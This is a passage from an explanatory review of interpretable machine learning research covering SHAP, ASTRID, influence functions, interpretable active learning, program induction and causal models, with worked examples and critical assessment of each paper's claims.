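Karczmarz and colleagues also found that rounding errors can change SHAP's results. With trees only four splits deep, different implementations of SHAP put the ten most important features in a health dataset in different orders. The researchers preferred Banzhaf values, which give every set S equal weight, because they were faster to compute and much less sensitive to rounding. On three of four datasets, Banzhaf values gave the same order for the top 20 features as SHAP.

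The main argument for keeping SHAP is that Banzhaf values do not generally add up to the prediction. This matters if people use the values as amounts, for example to explain how much each feature changed an insurance premium. Someone who only wants a ranking loses little by switching. Karczmarz and colleagues also reduced the running time for computing SHAP values from O(TLD²) to roughly O(TLD).

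### Finding features that work together

SHAP values can be accurate without showing that two features interact. In tree A, fever and cough each score 30, but these scores do not show that the model predicts a high risk only when both symptoms are present. LIME had a similar problem with "not bad". Lundberg and colleagues addressed the problem in SHAP in 2018 by separating the effect of a pair of features from each feature's own effect. In tree A, this gives 20 points to fever, 20 to cough and 20 to the combination. They also applied the method to a mortality model trained on 9,932 people, in which high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people.

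Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen (2017), in *Interpreting Classifiers through Attribute Interactions in Datasets*, looked for larger groups. Their method, ASTRID, tests whether a classifier still performs as well after the links between groups of features are broken:

1. Train a classifier on the original data and measure its accuracy on separate test data.
2. Propose a way to divide the features into groups.
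3. Within each class, shuffle the values of each group among the cases. Features in the same group move together, so their links survive.
4. Train the same kind of classifier on the shuffled data and test it on the unshuffled test data.
5. Repeat this 250 times and find the range that contains the middle 90% of the accuracies. The grouping passes if the original accuracy is no higher than the top of that range.

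Shuffling within a class preserves the information each group carries about the class and removes only the information that comes from combining groups. ASTRID looks for the grouping with the most groups that still passes the test. Trying every grouping would take too long, so it starts with all the features together and splits them step by step, on the assumption that accuracy falls as more real links between features are broken.

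Henelius and colleagues first tested ASTRID on 1,000 artificial cases with four features. The first two were informative only in combination, the third was somewhat informative alone, and the fourth was noise. ASTRID found the correct grouping with a random forest and with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between the classes. With naive Bayes, every grouping passed, as expected, because that classifier treats features as independent within each class and so cannot use interactions.

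The best example with real data predicted whether a person was a Republican or a Democrat from yes-or-no votes on 16 political issues. For the support vector machine, ASTRID put nine issues in one group, including crime, religious groups in schools, the MX missile and aid to the Nicaraguan Contras. The other seven, including immigration and education spending, each formed their own group. For the random forest, the largest group had only seven issues.

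The exact membership of these groups is uncertain. The final test used only 58 people, a quarter of the 232 in the dataset. The support vector machine's accuracy was 93.1% on the original data and ranged from 89.7% to 93.1% on the shuffled data, a difference of two people. Henelius and colleagues acknowledged that the method is random and that another run might find different groups.

A pass also does not prove that a grouping is right. The longer paper *Finding Statistically Significant Attribute Interactions* (Henelius, Puolamäki and Ukkonen, 2016) explains that a classifier that misses an interaction will not perform worse when shuffling destroys it. This probably happened in the workshop results on a chess dataset with 36 features, where the largest group had four features for the support vector machine and 21 for the more accurate random forest. Because ASTRID retrains the classifier,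 its results describe what that kind of classifier can learn from the data. They are less informative about a particular model that a bank or hospital already uses.

### Explaining why a system wants a label

Labeling a case can take a lot of work. A chemist, for example, may have to run an experiment to find out whether a reaction produces crystals. In active learning, the system chooses which cases people should label next, often those it is least certain about. *Interpretable Active Learning* (Phillips, Chang and Friedler, 2017) used LIME to explain the model's certainty instead of its prediction, to show experts why a case was worth labeling.

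They tried this on records of 6,172 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with a model that predicted whether each person would be rearrested within two years. For a 34-year-old man with 21 prior offences, the model's certainty was 0.88. In LIME's explanation, having more than 20 prior offences raised the certainty (weight 0.3), and being male lowered it slightly (−0.04).

Phillips and colleagues also defined a measure called uncertainty bias, to show whether a model is less certain about one group than about everyone else:

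uncertainty bias = 1 − (share of certain predictions in the group ÷ share of certain predictions outside it)

If 40% of predictions are certain for one group and 60% for everyone else, the bias is 1 − 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.33. Zero means no difference, and a negative number means a larger share of predictions are certain for the group than for others. This matters because a cautious decision-maker may treat people less favourably when predictions about them are uncertain.

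The rearrest model began with 400 labelled cases and had clear differences between racial groups. Active learning, which collects labels where the model is unsure, removed most of the difference between White and Hispanic people. But after 2,000 more queries, there was still considerable uncertainty bias against Black people.

Phillips and colleagues counted a prediction as certain if its certainty was at or above the median, so about half of all predictions count as certain however good the model is. A falling bias means that predictions for a group are becoming more certain relative to those for other groups, but predictions for every group could still be uncertain, or certain but wrong.

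ICML's proceedings index now links to a longer version of the paper, which the team presented at a 2018 conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. In it, the team adds explanations for batches of queries and points out that some of the 274 features in the chemistry data, such as weighted averages of atomic radii, mean little even to experienced chemists. An explanation that uses these features may be faithful to the model without helping anyone decide whether to run an experiment. The team didn't test the explanations with people in the workshop paper, so it is unknown whether they lead to better labelling decisions.

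*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) presents CAIPI, a system that lets users correct a model's explanations. With each query, CAIPI shows the user its prediction and a LIME explanation. If the prediction is right but the explanation relies on an irrelevant word, the user can mark that word. CAIPI then adds copies of the document to the training data with the word changed and the label kept, which teaches the model to ignore the word. The explanation thus helps the user correct bad reasoning that a correct label alone would leave in place.

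### Tracing a prediction to its training data

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017), which is separate from Koh's untitled workshop talk, presented a way to find the training examples most responsible for a prediction. It uses influence functions, which estimate how the prediction would differ if one example had been missing from the model's training. LIME and SHAP values instead describe how a trained model responds to an input.

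The direct approach is to remove the example, retrain the model and compare, but doing this for thousands of examples is too slow. Koh and Liang used a method from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. It calculates the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, and assumes that removing the example has a proportional effect. The influence of training example z on a test case is

I(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

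L is the loss, a measure of the model's error on one example. The gradient ∇L(z) is how that loss changes with each of the model's parameters. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average training loss curves, and so how strongly the rest of the data keeps the parameters from shifting. The gradient for the test case converts the shift in the parameters into a change in the test loss. With n training examples, removing z changes the test loss by about −I/n.

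A simple model shows how close the method's estimate can be. Suppose the model is the average of 100 numbers, the average is 50, and one of the numbers is 149. The method predicts that removing 149 will lower the average by 99/100, or 0.99, and the actual drop is 1.

The Hessian H of a network with millions of parameters is far too large to invert. Koh and Liang instead approximated the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient once per test case and reused it for every training example.

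The theory assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped and that training has reached the bottom. This is usually false for neural networks, so Koh and Liang compared the estimates with actual retraining. The two matched closely for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a neural network that had not finished training, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples. This was encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

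Koh and Liang's most useful example was a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital, using data on about 20,000 patients. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who were not readmitted, leaving four, three of whom had been. The model then made many errors on children in the test data. Inspecting its weights did not reveal the cause, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature for being a child. But when they calculated how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one misclassified child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. A developer could use this method to trace the error to its cause without already suspecting a problem with the data on children.

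In another test, they mislabeled 10% of the emails in a spam dataset. Checking the most influential emails first repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss first or checking at random.

The same calculation can help an attacker. Koh and Liang tested this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only its last layer. They altered training images by amounts too small to see, targeting one test image at a time. Changing one training image flipped the answer for 57% of the 591 test images that the network had classified correctly. Changing two flipped 77%, and changing ten flipped all but one. They expected larger training sets to be harder to attack.

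The method estimates the effect of small changes, and Koh and Liang left open how to measure the effect of a large group, such as all the patients from one hospital. Koh, Liang and others took up that problem in a 2019 paper on the accuracy of influence functions for groups.

Researchers soon applied influence functions to language too. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) contrasts them with the usual heatmaps, which highlight words in the input. In that paper, a positive score means that removing a training example should make the model less confident in its prediction, and a negative score means that removing it should make the model more confident. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) continued the discussion of what such estimates measure.

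## Models designed to be understood, and the case for causal models

Influence functions, LIME and SHAP explain a model without changing it. Other work at the Sydney workshop proposed models that people could read directly, or that would learn to generate their own explanations. In his invited talk, Tony Jebara raised the problem that people tend to take the relationships in a model to be causal, even when the model is readable.

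### Dividing a map into blocks

A city might want a crime map made up of a few areas, each with a single value. Tansey, Thomason and Scott (2017), in *Interpretable Low-Dimensional Regression via Data-Adaptive Smoothing*, presented a method for such problems, where there are only two or three features and a straight-line model is too crude. The method is called MVTV, and it works as follows:

1. Cut the range of each feature into q intervals, which gives a grid of q × q cells.
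2. Choose the q for which the variances inside the cells add up to the largest total. Cells with one observation or none add nothing, so this stops the grid from becoming too fine.
3. Average the observations in each cell, then smooth the averages so that similar neighbours merge into blocks.
4. Set the strength of the smoothing, λ, by testing different values on data left out of the fitting.

The smoothing step finds the cell values β that minimise

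½ Σ ηᵢ(ỹᵢ − βᵢ)² + λ Σ |βᵣ − βₛ|

Here ηᵢ is the number of observations in cell i and ỹᵢ is their average. The second sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring cells. Suppose there are two cells, with one observation each, and λ is 1. If the observations are 10 and 12, both cells get a fitted value of 11 and merge. If they are 10 and 20, the fitted values are 11 and 19, so the cells stay separate. The problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

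Tansey and colleagues compared MVTV with two other methods on 2014 crime reports from Austin, Texas. CART, which fits a decision tree, divided the city into a few huge blocks. CRISP smooths a grid, as MVTV does, but ties together whole rows and columns instead of neighbouring cells. It produced too many regions to be useful.

They also tested the maps on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw a patch of seven by seven cells with the middle one missing, and chose the shade of grey they thought belonged there. Each person saw two patches in four versions: the raw data and the output of each method. The team collected answers from 207 people on 190 patches, and discarded the answers of 37 people who failed a check with patches of a single colour.

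| Version | AIC (lower is better) | People's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | – | 0.0471 |
| CART | 11,139 | 0.0324 |
| CRISP | 18,326 | 0.0399 |
| MVTV | 10,328 | 0.0275 |

AIC is a standard score that adds a measure of misfit to a penalty for complexity, which here is the number of blocks. Using it therefore assumes that fewer blocks make a map easier to read. In *GapTV*, an earlier version of the work, Tansey and Scott (2017) defended the block count as a useful heuristic for what people find readable. Their method and CRISP had similar errors on that paper's simulated data, but CRISP soon approached one block per cell.

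The human study is a better test of readability, but its result is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. People did significantly better with MVTV than with the raw data, which was not true of CART or CRISP. But no smoothing method significantly beat another, so the study does not show that MVTV is easier to read than a decision tree. On Dhurandhar and colleagues' measure, δ would be about 0.58 for MVTV and 0.69 for CART, a gap that could be due to chance. Guessing a missing shade is also fairly different from what a city official would do with the map.

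The method's main limitation is that the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 intervals per feature, two features give 400 cells and five give 3.2 million, most of them empty in any ordinary dataset.

### Hidden traits in a cancer trial

Many datasets have many columns of different kinds. A hospital record, for example, may contain a blood measurement, a count, a diagnosis and a rating such as "low", "medium" or "high". In *General Latent Feature Modeling for Data Exploration Tasks*, Valera, Pradier and Ghahramani (2017) looked for a small set of hidden yes-or-no traits that could account for all the columns.

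In their model, each trait a person has adds a fixed amount to a hidden score for each column, and a function then converts the score into the type of value that column holds. Suppose one column is a rating, where a score below 0.5 means low, a score above 1.5 means high, and anything between means medium. If everyone starts at 0.2, one trait adds 1 and another adds 0.7, then a person with neither trait is low (0.2), a person with only the first is medium (1.2), and a person with both is high (1.9). The real model also includes random noise.

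The number of traits doesn't have to be chosen in advance, because the model uses the Indian buffet process, a statistical assumption under which each new person mostly shares traits that are already common but may also have new ones. An algorithm repeatedly redraws the traits and weights according to how well they fit the data. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of people and columns.

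The main example is a clinical trial, begun in the late 1960s, that randomly assigned 502 men with prostate cancer to different doses of the drug diethylstilbestrol (DES). Valera and colleagues used five of the 16 columns in the data: the stage of the cancer, the dose, the size of the tumour, the blood level of an enzyme called PAP, and whether and how the patient died. The model found four traits.

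| Traits present | Patients described | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stage 3, low average dose | About 15% die of prostate cancer |
| First | Stage 3, low average dose, larger tumour | About 40% die of prostate cancer |
| Second | Stage 3, high dose (5 mg), small tumour | Fewest deaths from prostate cancer, but about 50% die of vascular disease |
| Third | Stage 4, small tumour, medium PAP | Milder than the fourth group |
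| Fourth | Stage 4, larger tumour, highest PAP | Over 50% die of prostate cancer |

The second trait suggests that a high dose of DES protects against the cancer but endangers the heart and blood vessels. Earlier studies of the same trial had reached this conclusion, and Valera and colleagues took the agreement as support for their model. But they had chosen the five columns partly to bring out this relationship, so the example only recovers a known result.

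The second trait in the table combines a high dose with a small tumour, so a reader could wrongly credit the drug with all of the low cancer mortality, when small tumours could explain some of it. To measure the drug's effect, a researcher should compare everyone assigned the high dose with everyone assigned less, whatever their traits.

Valera and colleagues also applied the model to 20 psychiatric diagnoses and each person's sex from a large American survey. They found three traits: one for personality disorders, one for alcohol and drug problems together with antisocial personality disorder, and one for anxiety and mood disorders. People with the first trait were more likely than average to be men, and people with the third were more likely to be women. The workshop paper reports no test of whether doctors or other readers understand such traits correctly. The team's longer paper, *General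 Latent Feature Models for Heterogeneous Datasets* (2017), describes software that plots how each combination of traits changes each column. Users would normally read the results from these plots.

### Describing behaviour as a short program

*Using Program Induction to Interpret Transition System Dynamics* (Penkov and Ramamoorthy, 2017) studies systems that change over time, such as a pendulum or a computer playing a video game. Its system, the π-machine, takes a record of states and actions and searches for a short program that would produce the same actions. The programs are written in the style of LISP, which puts the operation first, so (+ 2 3) means 2 + 3.

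The user first chooses which variables a program may mention, for example the position of a ball. The search then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty program.
2. Take the best candidate so far and find the number or variable to which its error is most sensitive.
3. Replace that item with a simple operation, making a new candidate for each possibility. In the experiments, the operations were adding, subtracting and scaling.
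4. Adjust the numbers in each candidate by gradient descent, which means changing them in small steps that reduce the error.
5. Score each candidate by its error plus its complexity, and go back to step 2 unless the best one already matches the record.

The search adds a penalty of 10 points for each level of nesting, 5 for each adjustable number and 1 for each variable, so it favours short programs. Like A* search, a standard method for finding routes, it chooses the next candidate by adding the penalty so far to an estimate of the remaining distance. Ordinary A* would try every possible extension, whereas the π-machine extends a candidate in only one place at a time, which is faster but could miss a simpler program.

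*Explaining Transition Systems through Program Induction* (2017), an earlier and longer version of the paper, includes a piece of a learned program. A person had stacked cubes into a tower in a simulated two-dimensional world, and the π-machine's program for this contained the expression

`(+ loc [-0.05 1.17])`

This moves a location 0.05 units sideways and 1.17 units up, which is the program's equivalent of "above". The system worked out the numbers from the demonstration. The π-machine found a program for each of 300 such demonstrations.

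It also recovered the laws of motion of a pendulum in 18 rounds of search, from one second of simulated movement. This was a favourable case because the simulated acceleration was a weighted sum of position and speed, which the permitted operations can express exactly.

One test used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that had learned to play the video game Pong from screen images. Penkov and Ramamoorthy asked how the network moved its paddle when the ball was on its side of the screen. From a single game, the π-machine produced several candidate programs. The second-best moves the paddle to reduce its vertical distance from the ball. The best is similar but gives slightly more weight to the paddle's position than to the ball's. Penkov and Ramamoorthy concluded that this slightly damps the paddle's motion, and that the network had learned the dynamics of controlling the paddle.

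That reading is open to doubt. Suppose the rule is

movement = a · (ball position) − b · (paddle position)

with b slightly larger than a. Damping normally depends on speed, and this rule contains no speeds. If a is 1 and b is 1.05, the paddle stops when its position is the ball's divided by 1.05. The extra weight therefore gives a small offset, whose direction depends on where the scale starts. A program can be short enough for anyone to read and still be easy to misinterpret.

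Penkov and Ramamoorthy tested the program by having it play 100 games of Pong. It scored 11.1 on average, compared with 18.9 for the network and 9.3 for a human player. The program plays Pong well, but two players can do well with different moves, so its score doesn't show that it faithfully explains the network. A more direct check would be to count how often the program and the network choose the same move in new games, but the paper doesn't report this.

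Penkov and Ramamoorthy attributed the gap in scores to the detector that supplied the positions, which missed some of the information in the network's input. In Penkov's doctoral thesis, *Learning structured task related abstractions* (2019), the researcher instead supplies the program, and a neural network learns to extract the variables the program needs from images. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the network learned to estimate the cart's position and the pole's angle accurately but not their speeds, because the program could balance the pole without them.

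### A network that learns to explain itself

In *e-QRAQ*, Rosenbaum, Gao and Klinger (2017) trained a network to produce its own explanations. Few datasets contained explanations to learn from, so they built a simulator that generates short stories, hides some of the names and adds a question.

In one story, Silvia and Maria are on the porch. Someone whose name is hidden then goes from the porch to the boudoir, and the question is where Maria is. The software, called the agent, can answer at once or ask who a hidden person is. If it asks, it learns that the person was Silvia, so Maria must still be on the porch. The simulator also gives feedback on each move, such as a note that the agent guessed the right answer before it had enough information.

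At each turn, the network chose a question or an answer and produced a list as its explanation, rather than a comment of this kind. The list contained either the answers that were still possible or the hidden names worth asking about. Rosenbaum and colleagues trained the network on the choice and the list together, using the correct choices and lists from the simulator.

When answering, the network was right over 90% of the time, and its lists of possible answers had an F-score of 0.9. An F-score combines the share of listed items that are correct with the share of correct items that are listed, and 1 is perfect. When asking questions, the network was right only about half the time, and its lists of useful names had an F-score of 0.09. Having to list useful names also made it learn to play about four times more slowly, while listing possible answers did no harm.

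Rosenbaum and colleagues described this as a strong correlation between prediction quality and explanation quality. They gave no coefficient and compared only two pairs of numbers. Any two points lie exactly on a straight line, so a correlation calculated from them would be perfect whatever the cause. The pattern was nearly the same in more than five training runs, which makes it reliable for this network and these stories, but the repeated runs did not add a third kind of explanation to the comparison.

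Even a real correlation would not show that the explanations are faithful, because the simulator compares each list with the facts of the story, not with what the network used to make its choice. If the network wrongly treated the cellar as a possible answer, a list that included the cellar would lose marks for accurately reflecting its reasoning, while a correct list would get full marks despite hiding the mistake. The results for questions also suggest that the network's choices and its lists can differ, since it picked a useful name about half the time but almost never listed the useful names correctly.

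*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) later tested explanations against the model's own behaviour through counterfactual simulation, partly on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. An explanation that is true of the world but not of the model should score poorly on such a test, whereas in e-QRAQ it would receive a perfect score.

### Jebara on reading models as causal

At Netflix, Jebara worked with models that people use to make decisions, such as which messages to send and how to promote original shows. In the abstract published by ICML, Jebara argued that a model can predict very well and still disappoint a user who expects the relationships in it to be causal. Its predictions may also become inaccurate once someone acts on them. The pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is an example.

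Jebara's remedy was to build models that capture causes. One technique in the abstract uses instrumental variables, which change the suspected cause but have no other connection with the outcome.

Suppose a streaming service wants to know whether watching more makes members more likely to keep their subscriptions. Members who watch an extra hour a week are 12 percentage points more likely to stay. But people who love films both watch more and stay longer, so some of the 12 points may have nothing to do with the viewing itself. The company therefore sends a message about new shows to a random half of its members. Those who get it watch 5.2 hours a week and 91% of them stay. The others watch 5.0 hours and 90% stay. The estimated effect of viewing is

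(91 − 90) / (5.2 − 5.0) = 5 points per hour

Two-stage least squares, which Jebara also listed, gives the same answer and can handle more variables. The first stage predicts each member's viewing from the message alone, as either 5.2 or 5.0 hours. The second stage fits a line relating retention to this predicted viewing, and its slope is 5. Love of films cannot distort the prediction, because members were chosen at random to get the message.

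The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The message must change viewing. The company can check this, but a small change makes the estimate fragile. If the true increase were 0.1 hours instead of 0.2, the answer would be 10 points per hour.
- Nothing that affects retention may also influence who gets the message. Random sending takes care of this.
- The message must affect retention only through viewing. If it also reminds members that they like the service, and this accounts for 0.4 of the 1-point rise, the true effect of viewing is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 points per hour. The company's figures for messages, viewing and retention would look the same in either case.
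- If viewing affects some members more than others, the message must not make anyone watch less. The estimate is then an average for the members whose viewing it changed, and may not apply to people who ignored it.

The third assumption is usually the hardest to defend, because it rests on knowledge of how people respond to messages, not on the data. A reader who sees only "5 points per hour" can't tell how much that estimate depends on the assumption.

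### Are causal models simpler?

Jebara also suggested that causal models "can surprisingly recover more interpretable and simpler models" than purely predictive ones, because a causal model can ignore relationships that help with prediction but are not causal. In the streaming example, a predictive model might use whether a member owns a large television or reads film reviews, since both are signs that the member will stay. A model of what the company can change could leave both out.

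But a causal model can also need more variables than a predictive one. A barometer reading may be enough to predict a storm, but moving the needle does not change the weather, and a model of what causes storms would need temperature, humidity, wind and much else. Similarly, in the pneumonia model, knowing that a patient had asthma was enough to predict deaths under the hospital's existing practice. To predict what would happen if that practice changed, a model would also have to include the treatment and how it affects survival.

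A causal model is simpler when it mostly drops spurious variables, and more complicated when it has to replace one convenient proxy with many causes. Jebara's abstract allows for both, saying only that sparser models "can potentially emerge". It also says that causal models do better when people intervene and that staff adopt them more widely, but it gives no figures for either claim.

A causal model can also be a black box. If the company replaced the straight line in the second stage with a large neural network, it could still estimate the effect of viewing as long as the assumptions held, but nobody could follow the calculation. Conversely, SHAP values can show how much a retention model relies on viewing hours, but not whether persuading members to watch more would keep them from leaving.
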